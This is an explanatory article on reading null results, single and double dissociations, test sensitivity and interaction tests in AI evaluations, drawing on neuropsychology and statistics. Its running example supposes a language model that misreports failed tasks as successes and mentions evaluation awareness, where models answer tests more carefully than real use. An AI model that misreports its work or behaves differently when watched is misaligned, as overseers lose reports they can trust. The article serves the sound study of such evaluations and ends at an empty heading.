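# Interpreting null results in AI evaluations: single dissociations and test sensitivity

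## What null results, dissociations and test sensitivity are

A study has a null result when it detects no effect, or no instance of the behaviour it looked for. Evaluations of AI models produce many null results. For example, a safety score may not change after a round of training, or a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) may find none. How informative a null result is depends on test sensitivity, the probability that a test detects an effect or behaviour of a stated size when it is present. When a study takes two measures and detects a change in only one, researchers call this a dissociation and often infer that the two measures depend on separate mechanisms inside the model.

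Suppose a developer has a language model that complies with too many harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer runs two tests before and after fine-tuning. The first gives the model 500 harmful requests and measures the share it refuses. The second gives the model 200 scenarios, newly drawn each time, in which it has failed at a task and a user asks how the task went. The deception score is the share of answers that a grader marks as claiming success. The refusal rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the deception score goes from 20% to 19%. The developer reports that fine-tuning improved refusal and left deception unchanged, and may add that refusal and deception must be separate things in the model.

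Here, fine-tuning is the manipulation, which is the change an experimenter makes. The refusal rate and the deception score are the measures, which are the quantities the experimenter scores. A measure is only a proxy for the thing of interest, and the choice of proxy matters even for something as simple as refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) separates refusals from safe responses, since a model can respond harmlessly to a harmful request without refusing it. Similarly, the developer's deception score covers only one form of deception, false claims of success, in one kind of situation.

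### Three readings of the unchanged score

The simplest interpretation of the deception score is that training on refusals had no effect, or one too small to matter, on the model's tendency to misreport its failures.

The sample may also have been too small to show an effect. If fine-tuning had really cut the rate of false reports from 20% to 15%, a comparison using 200 scenarios before and 200 after would miss the improvement about three times in four, because chance moves the score by several points in either direction. Testing more scenarios would make the improvement easier to detect.

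The test may also be unable to register the effect, whatever its size. Suppose the grader marks only outright claims of success, but the main change in the model is that it now admits failures it used to not mention. The score would not change. It would also not change if both versions of the model recognised the scenarios as tests (evaluation awareness) and answered them more carefully than they would answer a real user. Running 2,000 more scenarios of the same kind would not fix either problem, because it would only give the developer a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

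These readings can be true together, and the figures 20% and 19% aren't enough to tell which are true. The rise in refusals is different, because a trial that finds a difference also shows that it could detect one, while a trial that finds no difference generally contains no such direct evidence. Drug regulators dealt with this asymmetry long before AI evaluators did. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. So the rise in refusals, if it is not a fluke, is evidence that the refusal test can detect a difference. It is not evidence that the deception test can, because that test has its own scenarios, grader and sample.

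### Terms for what the sample could have shown

Several standard terms describe the second reading more exactly, including the p-value, which is often misread. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the analysis were correct, including the hypothesis under test. The p-value for the deception score is about 0.8, which means that if fine-tuning made no difference, roughly four out of five such comparisons would still show a gap of one point or more. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

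The developer's result is clearly not significant, but that does not show that fine-tuning had no effect on deception. Greenland and colleagues list this inference among common misinterpretations. A large p-value indicates only that the data would not be unusual if there were no effect. The same data would also not be unusual under many other hypotheses, including that deception fell by a quarter.

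A confidence interval shows this by giving the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, given the assumptions of the analysis. For the deception score, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about seven. (If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.) The data are therefore compatible with fine-tuning that almost halved the rate of false reports, and also with fine-tuning that raised it by a third. "No significant change" is a correct description of this result, but it leaves out how wide that range is.

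Statistical power is the chance, calculated before a study, that the study will give a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It is the part of test sensitivity that sample size and noise determine. The developer's power to detect a fall from 20% to 15% is only about one in four. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here that is a fall of about ten points, so the study would probably detect a halving of deception but could not be relied on to detect a much smaller fall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect because it clarifies what a null result can support.

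Researchers disagree somewhat about how much to rely on these figures after the data have been collected. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models train on their own output, recommends stating power for every null comparison. Greenland and colleagues accept power as a tool for planning studies but prefer the interval for interpreting results. In the example, both measures show that the sample was too small to rule out a substantial improvement. To claim that any change was negligible, the developer would need an equivalence test, which requires deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter (Patra and Jha, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026).

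### Terms for what the test could have registered

Reliability is the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the developer ran the deception test twice on the same ten models and they ranked in a quite different order the second time, the test would have low reliability, and a real change in any one model would be hard to see. High reliability doesn't rule out the third reading, because a grader can consistently overlook misleading omissions.

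Floor and ceiling effects occur when scores are so close to the bottom or top of the scale that the test cannot show a real change. If the original model had falsely claimed success in only 1% of the scenarios, the deception score could hardly have fallen, even if the model had become much more honest in situations where lying was more tempting. Similarly, the refusal score could hardly have risen if the original model had already refused 99% of the requests.

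The most direct way to check a test is to run a positive control, a case known to contain the effect, and see whether the test detects it. The developer could train a copy of the model to conceal its failures and run it through the same 200 scenarios. If the copy's score were also near 20%, the developer could conclude very little from the fine-tuned model's null result. If the score rose to 70%, the developer would know that the test can detect concealment of that kind and roughly that size. The developer would need separate controls for smaller shifts or subtler forms of deception.

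Checks like these are established practice in some parts of psychology. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan of a study before its results exist. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidelines ask researchers to describe in advance any checks that the study must pass for its test of the hypothesis to be valid, such as positive controls and the absence of floor and ceiling effects. Fixing the checks beforehand keeps them independent of whether the hypothesis turns out to be right. If a developer looks for faults in the deception test only after an unwelcome result, they will probably find some.

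### Single and double dissociations

The developer's pair of results is a single dissociation: a manipulation changes measure A, and the study detects no change in measure B. It becomes a double dissociation if another manipulation has the opposite pattern. Suppose the developer goes back to the original model and fine-tunes a second copy, this time on examples of candid reports about failed tasks. A double dissociation would look like this:

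| Manipulation | Refusal rate | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Rises | No change detected |
| Fine-tuning on candid reports | No change detected | Falls |

The first row alone is the single dissociation. The full table contains two null results, one in each row, and each is open to all three readings. Adding the second manipulation strengthens the case for separate mechanisms in other ways, but the tests still need to be sensitive, because an insensitive test could produce either null result.

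The vocabulary comes from the study of brain injury. Neuropsychologists examine people with a lesion, an area of damaged tissue, and record which abilities are impaired and which are spared. Caplan (2018), in *Double Dissociation*, credits the term "double dissociation" to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who proposed it in 1955. Teuber was considering the finding that damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. As Davies (2010) recounts in a separate work, also titled *Double Dissociation*, Teuber thought that even if touch were spared, this would not be enough to conclude that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because sight might simply be "more vulnerable" to temporal damage than touch. He wanted a second lesion, elsewhere, that impaired touch and spared sight.

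Teuber said that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Later neuropsychologists did not take this to mean that a double dissociation guarantees the conclusion. Davies treats it as one piece of evidence among others, to be explained by whichever theory best explains all the evidence.

Sternberg (1999) extended a closely related test beyond brain damage to experiments on mental processes in general. Experimental manipulations, which he called factors, took the place of lesions. To show that two parts of a process are separately modifiable, an experimenter needs one factor that influences the first part and leaves the second invariant, and another that does the reverse. "Invariant" is a stronger claim than "no change detected", and most of the difficulties with dissociations involve the difference between the two.

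AI researchers have since adopted both the method and the terms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and disrupts parts of a model to see which language functions fail. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) uses "double dissociation" to describe the effects of two kinds of disturbance to a model's internal activity. The same logic applies to manipulations that don't resemble lesions, such as a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning.

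### Two claims that a null result is used to support

The developer in the example made two claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

The first claim is that the behaviour is unchanged, meaning that the model misreports its failures as often as it did before. A similar claim is that a behaviour is absent, as when a red team fails to provoke some harmful act and the developer concludes that the model does not do it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is about claims of absence. Both claims concern a single behaviour, and supporting either one requires a test that would probably have detected the behaviour, or a change in it, at any size that matters. The developer studying misreported failures does not have such a test. Its sample could easily miss a fall of five points, and without a positive control it has no direct evidence that the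 grader would detect the forms of deception it cares about.

The second claim is that refusal and deception have different causes inside the model. These data can support it only if the first claim is true. If the rate of false reports really fell from 20% to 14% and the test missed it, then fine-tuning changed both behaviours, and there is no dissociation to explain.

Suppose the developer fixes these problems. It runs several thousand scenarios, improves the grader, adds a positive control, and can show that any change in deception was too small to matter. The first claim then holds, but the second still needs more support.

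The developer first has to compare the two changes with each other. A significant change in one measure and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ. Neuropsychologists have faced the same problem with single patients. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, a pair of case reports, uses a criterion that compares a patient's gap between two tasks with the gaps that healthy people show on the same tasks. The developer's comparison is difficult because refusal points and deception points are not a common unit, and the example doesn't establish how large a change in one to expect for a one-point change in the other. The observed changes of twenty points in refusal and one point in deception therefore can't be compared directly.

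Teuber's worry also applies here. Suppose a single disposition, such as caution, governs both behaviours. A slight increase in caution might make the model refuse many more harmful requests, while its reports about failed tasks might change only after a much larger increase. Mild fine-tuning would then raise the refusal rate and leave deception itself unchanged, even though one mechanism controls both. A better deception test would not settle whether any pattern of results can rule out this kind of explanation, because that is a formal question about mechanisms.

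The developer needs only the first claim to decide whether this fine-tuned model still needs separate work on honesty before release. The developer needs the second claim to draw a general conclusion, such as that no amount of training on refusals will make a model more honest, or that engineers can adjust one trait without disturbing the other.

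## When one changed measure and one unchanged measure imply separate mechanisms

The developer could not learn from a larger sample whether a single disposition, such as caution, could raise the refusal rate without affecting false reports. This question is easier to answer if we assume that every score is exact, although real scores are noisy and unequal noise can itself create dissociations. We can then ask which patterns of scores could come from one latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers assume drives one or more measured scores.

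### One variable behind two scores

Suppose one latent variable, x, drives two test scores, A and B. Each score follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle.

A = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 3))

B = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + 1))

The curves differ only in position. A reaches 50% at x = 3 and B at x = −1, so A is the harder test. A manipulation lowers x from 4 to 2.

| Score | x = 4 | x = 2 | Change |
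|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% | −46 points |
| B | 99% | 95% | −4 points |

A and B depend on a single mechanism, but the manipulation greatly lowered A's score and hardly lowered B's because A is on the steep part of its curve and B is on the flat part. A researcher who saw only the scores might infer two mechanisms. If the manipulation had lowered x to −1, A would have dropped to 2% and B to 50%, and the researcher would have reported damage to both.

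B did fall by four points, and the researcher would notice this with exact scores. An exactly unchanged B would be stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, but only if B responds to every change in x, however small. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) explain this condition with a barometer. A strictly monotonic barometer responds to any change in air pressure, while a weakly monotonic one sometimes sticks but never moves systematically in the wrong direction. They argue that no psychological measure can plausibly be strictly monotonic, and the same is probably true of most tests of AI models. For example, if B were a pass-or-fail test with a pass mark of 90%, x could fall from 4 to 2 without changing the result.

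### Task difficulty and the resource argument

Neuropsychologists framed this problem in terms of task difficulty. Davies discusses the version in Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Shallice imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words, since rare words are just harder to read.

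Shallice's general argument assumes that each mental system has a certain amount of some resource. As damage reduces the resource, performance on any task that uses the system gets worse or stays the same. Performance on two tasks that use the same system can still decline at different rates. Shallice called a dissociation produced this way a resource artefact. The example with A and B is a resource artefact, with x as the resource.

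The argument is much less convincing when the patient gets worse at the easier task but not the harder one. Suppose that after the damage A is still at 73%, while B has fallen from 99% to 60%. On the curves above, A is at 73% only if x is still 4, but then B would still be at 99%, so no value of x fits both scores.

When the easier task is impaired and the harder task is spared, an ordinary difference in difficulty no longer explains the result. A single system could still produce this pattern if slight damage severely impaired the easier task but not the harder one. That is possible, because a task's difficulty for healthy people need not match its vulnerability to damage, but the claim needs its own evidence. Sparing of the harder task therefore weakens the resource explanation without eliminating it.

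To use this argument, a researcher has to know which task is harder, and for AI models this is often unclear. For example, it isn't obvious whether honest reporting or refusal is harder to train into a model.

### Two opposite declines from one baseline

A second manipulation can do better. Suppose that A and B both start at 80%, and that two manipulations, P and Q, have opposite effects:

| Condition | A | B |
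|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Manipulation P | 50% | 80% |
| Manipulation Q | 80% | 50% |

One latent variable x cannot produce this table if each score rises or stays level as x increases. To prove this, let x_P and x_Q be the values of x under P and Q.

1. A is lower under P (50%) than under Q (80%). If x_P were equal to x_Q or above it, A would be at least as high under P as under Q. So x_P must be below x_Q.
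2. B is lower under Q (50%) than under P (80%). By the same reasoning, x_Q must be below x_P.
3. These two statements contradict each other, so no single variable of this kind exists.

The proof allows the curves to have any shape, including long flat stretches, so it covers every resource artefact in which a single resource drives both tasks. It doesn't use the baseline or require either score to stay exactly where it was. If A were 77% under Q and B were 75% under P, the contradiction would be the same. The proof requires only a cross-over, meaning that A is lower under P than under Q while B is lower under Q than under P.

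A cross-over consists of two differences that a researcher can detect, so unlike a single dissociation, it doesn't depend on a null result. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prefer changes in opposite directions to null results for this reason. They study unconscious perception, where experimenters briefly flash a shape, called the prime, before a second shape that partly hides it. Under some conditions, a longer delay between the two shapes increases the prime's effect on people's response times but makes people worse at identifying the prime. A single source of conscious information can't explain both trends if more of it would increase both the prime's effect and people's accuracy. Researchers therefore don't have to show that people saw nothing of the prime.

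To find a cross-over, the researcher has to compare the two patients with each other on each task. Shallice warned that a single resource can explain two patients who are each better at a different task. Suppose that performance on task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and a severely damaged patient 5% and 20%. Each does better on a different task, but the severely damaged patient scores lower than the other on both, so there is no cross-over.

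### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that both scores rise with the variable. It applies to improvements as well as declines, so it covers the developer's hypothetical double dissociation, in which each kind of fine-tuning improved one behaviour and left the other unchanged. That result would rule out a single variable, such as caution, that makes a model both refuse more and report more honestly.

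The proof does not rule out a single variable, such as guardedness, that makes a model refuse more and admit less. Training on refusals could make the model more guarded, and training on candid reports could make it less guarded. Refusals might not fall when the model became less guarded, because the requests it was still refusing were blatantly harmful. False reports might not increase when it became more guarded, because the failures in the remaining scenarios were too obvious to hide. One variable would then produce both results, because the two kinds of training change it in opposite directions and it has opposite effects on refusing requests and admitting failures.

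Two manipulations that move a single variable x in opposite directions can falsely suggest separate mechanisms, even when scores A and B both rise with x. Suppose A is at its floor at baseline and B is at its ceiling. Raising x then improves A without changing B, while lowering x reduces B without changing A. This is a double dissociation if a change in either direction counts, but x alone explains it. There is no cross-over, because both scores are higher when x is raised than when it is lowered.

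The proof also fails when a score peaks at some intermediate value of the variable. Davies describes simulations in which Christopher Kello and colleagues trained a neural network until it gave the correct output for every training item. During training, they fixed the input gain of the hidden units (those between the network's input and output) at 1. They then obtained a double dissociation by varying that one setting between low and high values. A network trained at one value can get worse when the value changes in either direction, and increases and decreases may harm different tasks.

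### Reversed association and state-trace plots

Researchers often don't know in which direction a latent variable affects each score. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can imitate both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter test called reversed association. In a reversed association, two measures move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. At least three conditions are necessary, as in this example:

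| Condition | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% |

Scores A and B both rise from condition 1 to condition 2. From condition 2 to condition 3, A rises and B falls. No single variable x can produce these scores if each score is monotonic, meaning that it only ever rises with x or only ever falls with x. Because A rises at both steps, x must either increase at both steps or decrease at both steps. B would then also have to change in the same direction at both steps, but it rises and then falls.

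Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, contrasts this pattern with a plain cross-over between two measures. If A rises and B falls across all the conditions, a single mechanism is still possible, because A might increase with the mechanism's output while B decreases. Kadlec and van Rooij write in *Beyond Existence* that a plain cross-over rules out a single mechanism only if the researcher is willing to assume that all the relationships run in the same direction. A reversed association rules it out without that assumption, although each relationship must still be monotonic.

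A state-trace plot, a method the psychologist Donald Bamber set out in 1979, makes the pattern visible. It has one measure on each axis and one dot for each condition. The latent variable does not appear on the plot, so the researcher doesn't need to know its values or the shape of either curve. If one variable drives both scores monotonically, the dots must lie on a line that only climbs or only descends. The dots for the example are at (50, 50), (70, 70) and (90, 60), and no such line passes through all three.

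A perfect double dissociation does not pass this test. The earlier table gives dots at (50, 80), (80, 80) and (80, 50), and a line can run level through the first two and then drop straight down to the third. If the "spared" scores fall slightly, moving the dots for P and Q to (50, 75) and (77, 50), no line that only rises or only falls can pass through all three. Small declines in the spared measures therefore strengthen the case against a single variable, although researchers hoping for a clean dissociation might see them as a flaw.

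In *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*, Jones, Pincham and colleagues (2020) applied the method to an experiment on attention. Participants watched a rapid stream of characters, reported two targets, and rated how clearly they had seen the second one. People often miss a second target that appears between about 100 and 500 milliseconds after the first. When the second target immediately followed the first, participants reported it somewhat more accurately than at slightly longer delays, but they did not rate it as more visible. The researchers plotted accuracy against visibility for each delay and found evidence that the relationship was not monotonic. They concluded that people can apparently store an item in memory with little or no conscious experience of it.

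The test works in only one direction. As Jones and colleagues note, dots that lie on a rising line don't show that a single process is at work. Two separate processes may have moved together in the conditions the researcher happened to choose. Averaging over several people can also turn monotonic individual patterns into a non-monotonic one, or the reverse. The same would be true of scores averaged over several models.

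A successful reversed association also has limits as evidence. Dunn and Kirsner held that it requires functionally independent processes, meaning that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counter-example in which two processes have efficiencies p₁ and p₂, and p₂ = −(p₁)², so p₁ completely determines p₂. The score on one task is p₁ + p₂, and the score on another is p₂.

| p₁ | Task 1: p₁ + p₂ | Task 2: p₂ |
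|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.64 |

The units are arbitrary, so the negative scores don't matter. The scores move in opposite directions between the first two rows and fall together between the last two. This is a reversed association, but nobody could change one process without changing the other. An engineer who wants to adjust one trait of a model without changing another therefore needs more than a reversed association.

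### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even when the data rule out a single variable, the two tasks may still share nearly all of their mechanisms. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely, except that each uses one tiny component the other doesn't. Damage to either component produces a dissociation, and the double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme. He gives the example of two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts. Each can eat what the other can't, but it would be wrong to infer that the body has separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

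Chater then gives an example without specialised components. One athlete gets blisters from practising the javelin and another gets them from putting the shot. Both events use the same hand and essentially the whole motor system, but they press on different parts of the hand, so each athlete becomes bad at one event and stays good at the other.

He also describes a case in which the two tasks depend equally on every component. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises only because the two tasks have different fallbacks.

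Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, reaches a similar conclusion from Shallice's own idea of resources. Suppose tasks A and B both use the same two modules. A needs 80% of module 1's capacity and 30% of module 2's, and B needs the reverse. If damage halves module 1's capacity, A fails and B is unaffected. If damage halves module 2's capacity, B fails and A is unaffected. The double dissociation correctly indicates that more than one quantity is involved, but neither module is used for only one task.

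David Plaut built a working example, which Davies describes. Plaut's neural network read words by way of their meanings, and it used all of its connections for both concrete and abstract words. When he removed 20% of the connections that formed a first estimate of a word's meaning, the network's reading of abstract words declined much more than its reading of concrete words. When he removed 70% of the connections that refined this estimate, its reading of concrete words declined more. Concrete words had more features in the network's representation of meaning, so reading them depended more on the refining stage and less on an accurate first estimate.

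Sometimes it makes little sense to speak of modules. Shallice considered two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. The damage has affected different places in one continuous space, not separate systems for vision at 9 degrees and vision at 15 degrees.

In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations in an arbitrary modular system typically do not reveal its actual modules.

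### Damaged neural networks

Artificial neural networks are useful for studying this problem because researchers know how the networks were built. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to follow a rule and its exceptions, damaged the networks in various ways, and looked for dissociations between the two.

A typical network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. Its main task was to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, however, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. During training, the researchers presented each exception twice as often as each ordinary string. They did not build separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. These were some of the strongest dissociations they found:

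| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all connection strengths together | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a clear double dissociation in a single network, and each half required removing only one connection. Bullinaria and Chater attributed this to the network's small size rather than to separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. In a network this small, a few units and connections have a large influence on the output, so removing one can harm performance on one group of strings more than the other even if it has no identifiable function of its own.

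Some dissociations did not depend on learning. The researchers also tested 10,000 networks with random connection strengths. Such networks should make errors equally often on both kinds of string. By chance, about 100 of them should have shown a difference significant at the 1% level, but 806 did. When the researchers defined the rule and exceptions differently, dissociations became rarer than chance would predict. The choice of tasks alone can therefore make dissociations common or rare.

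It is unclear how far these findings apply to large networks. The network in the table had twice as many hidden units as it needed, and individual units still mattered. In a bigger network, each unit would normally matter less, so the small-network explanation should become weaker. But genuine modules might also become harder to find. Bullinaria and Chater imagined, but did not train, a network of 400 units that contains two modules of 100 units each. Random damage of any substantial size would almost never hit one module and miss the other.

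Researchers can damage a network of any size by rescaling all its connections together. In Bullinaria and Chater's tasks, this produced only single dissociations, in which the network generally lost the exceptions and kept the rule. The resource argument predicts this result if the exceptions are harder. Anyone who disables part of a language model, which has billions of connections, has to consider both that the part had a specific function and that one task was simply more fragile.

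### Dissociations as ordinary evidence

Some of this criticism is aimed at the claim that a dissociation can prove separate mechanisms, but few neuropsychologists claim this. Davies treats dissociations as ordinary evidence and points out that in any science, a theory that explains the evidence has to go beyond it, so the evidence cannot logically guarantee the theory. Researchers can instead choose the theory that best explains the evidence, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. On this view, the examples from Chater and the neural networks add rival explanations that researchers have to consider, but they don't show that dissociations are worthless.

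Glymour asked when a method is guaranteed to eventually reach the correct architecture, given every pattern of damage that the architecture allows. One of his examples has two inputs, say spoken and written words, and two outputs, say speaking a word and writing it down. Each pairing of an input with an output is a capacity, so there are four. Suppose that all four pass through one shared module. If damage is all or nothing, destroying the module removes all four capacities, and cutting an input or output line removes two. So if a patient has lost exactly one capacity, this diagram must be wrong.

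If damage can be partial, the same patient proves nothing, because slight damage to the shared module might remove only the most demanding of the four capacities. Glymour concluded that even simple problems like this appear hopeless unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of how demanding each capacity is. Rather than give up, he thought, the field should concentrate on making good cases about the relative demands of different tasks.

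Davies replies that neuropsychology only needs data from patients that can shift the balance of support between competing theories, not a method that is certain to find the correct architecture. This seems right about how evidence works, but Glymour's practical point still stands. If researchers know nothing about the relative demands of two tasks, a dissociation between them may shift the balance very little, because the rival theories predict it about equally well. Bullinaria and Chater similarly say that a pattern favours a theory to the extent that the theory predicts it and its rivals do not.

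Two patients show how strong this evidence can be. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory, because after brain surgery he could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat back six digits. Shallice recalled that when he first heard about patient KF, who did not fit the theory, he called the case "theoretically impossible". KF's short-term memory was so poor that when he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally.

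KF's results are only a single dissociation, but they were strong evidence because the leading theory ruled them out. HM's results strengthened that evidence. Without them, someone might have argued that repeating digits was harder than learning word pairs. That explanation is hard to maintain when another patient can repeat digits but can't learn. The two cases shifted support towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

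### When a single dissociation is good evidence

Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories if whole classes of them cannot reproduce it. He mentions people with phonological dyslexia, who can read familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, a pattern that challenges some neural network models of reading. A researcher can rule out a model this way only if the model is specific enough to predict what should have happened to the unchanged measure.

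The developer's rival theory, that caution governs both refusals and honest reporting, is not yet specific enough, because it allows honesty to improve a lot, a little or not at all when the refusal rate rises from 60% to 80%. The developer could make it more specific by measuring how the two scores move under another kind of training.

Suppose the developer has saved several versions of the same model from a run of general safety training. As before, every score is exact. This time the developer counts honest reports, so a deception score of 20% becomes an honesty score of 80%.

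| Model | Refusal rate | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 80% |
| General safety training, halfway | 70% | 85% |
| General safety training, complete | 80% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 80% | 80% |

The last row alone is a single dissociation, but comparing it with the halfway version makes it much more informative. The model fine-tuned on refusals refuses more often than the halfway version but reports honestly less often. No single variable that improves both behaviours can explain this cross-over. Both scores rise between the original model and the halfway version, so adding the original model turns the pattern into a reversed association. The developer can then rule out a single variable without assuming that it improves both behaviours, provided that each score still changes monotonically with it.

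The saved versions also show that the honesty test is sensitive enough to register the kind of improvement that general safety training produces. With them, the developer only has to show that the fine-tuned model is less honest than the halfway version, a difference that a large enough sample could detect, rather than prove that fine-tuning on refusals left honesty exactly unchanged.

Chater's possibilities would remain: refusal and honest reporting might still share most of their mechanisms, and another form of refusal training might still improve honesty. But the developer would have good evidence that caution wasn't the only variable involved. Without the saved versions or comparable information, caution alone predicts the developer's single dissociation about as well as two separate mechanisms do.

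## How unequal tests produce false dissociations

Some tests are noisier than others, so a manipulation can change two behaviours equally and still produce a significant change on one test but not the other.

### Significant on one test but not on the other

Suppose a manipulation raises score A by 10 points and score B by 6, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. An effect divided by its standard error is a z-score, and the effect is significant at the conventional level if its z-score is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

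| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Effect on B | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Difference between the effects | 4 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

The third row gives little reason to think the effects differ, though a researcher who looked only at the first two rows might report a dissociation. The standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, larger than that of either effect, because the difference includes the errors of both estimates. If the manipulation had the same effect on A and B, about half of such studies would still find a gap of four points or more.

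Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern put this point in the title of their article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Their argument applies even to p-values far from the 0.05 threshold, so it is more than a complaint that the threshold is arbitrary. A later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would dismiss. The z-scores are 2.8 and 1.3, so if they came from two identical experiments, the difference between the results would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

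The error is common even in leading journals. Researchers checked 513 neuroscience articles from 2009 and 2010 and found 157 that made a comparison where it could occur. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 made the error at least once. In about a third of the 79, a test of the difference would clearly have been significant, so the conclusion was probably safe. In the others, the articles did not give enough information to tell.

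### Testing the difference directly

The correct procedure is to test the third row of the table. Statisticians call this difference between two effects an interaction:

interaction = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The standard error of 5.7 assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the same people or prompts contribute to both scores, the errors may be correlated, and the calculation has to include that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error in the example to 4 and raise z to 1.0.

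Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, proposed that a single patient shows a dissociation only if the patient has a deficit on task X, scores within normal limits on task Y, and performs significantly differently on the two tasks. In their simulations, these criteria rarely identified a dissociation in a healthy person.

Interaction tests need a lot of data. If the true difference in the example were four points, a study would need about 16 times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This may be one reason researchers are tempted to compare significance levels instead.

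In the developer's results from the earlier sections, the 19-point gap between the improvements in refusal and deception has a standard error of about five, so chance is a poor explanation for it. However, a significant interaction between two scores doesn't show that fine-tuning affected refusal more than honesty.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

One reason is that the size of a change depends on how researchers measure it, especially near the ends of a scale. Consider two improvements in accuracy:

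| Accuracy | Rise in points | Share of errors removed | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 40% | 0.85 |
| 90% to 98% | 8 | 80% | 1.69 |

The first improvement is larger in percentage points, but the second removes a larger share of the errors and is larger in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The logistic curves in the previous section become straight lines on the log-odds scale. An interaction test in percentage points and one in log-odds could both be significant and have opposite signs.

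*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains the problem with a hypothetical memory experiment. People try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. In the first condition, their recall is better and declines less over time, so they seem to forget more slowly. But suppose the chance of a correct answer levels off as the quality of the stored information increases. A small decline in recall near the top of the curve might then reflect a large loss of information. Depending on the shape of the curve, people in the first condition could be forgetting more slowly, at the same rate or faster.

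Loftus argued that researchers who know only that a score rises with the underlying quantity can safely interpret only cross-over interactions. In the memory experiment, a cross-over would mean that the condition with better recall after 5 seconds had worse recall after 20. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls interactions without a cross-over "removable" because a change of scale can make them disappear.

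Loftus's example used the same measure throughout, whereas the developer's two tests have no common unit. The gap between refusal and deception is significant in both points and log-odds, but it might arise only because the deception test is less responsive than the refusal test.

### Why the better test shows the larger deficit

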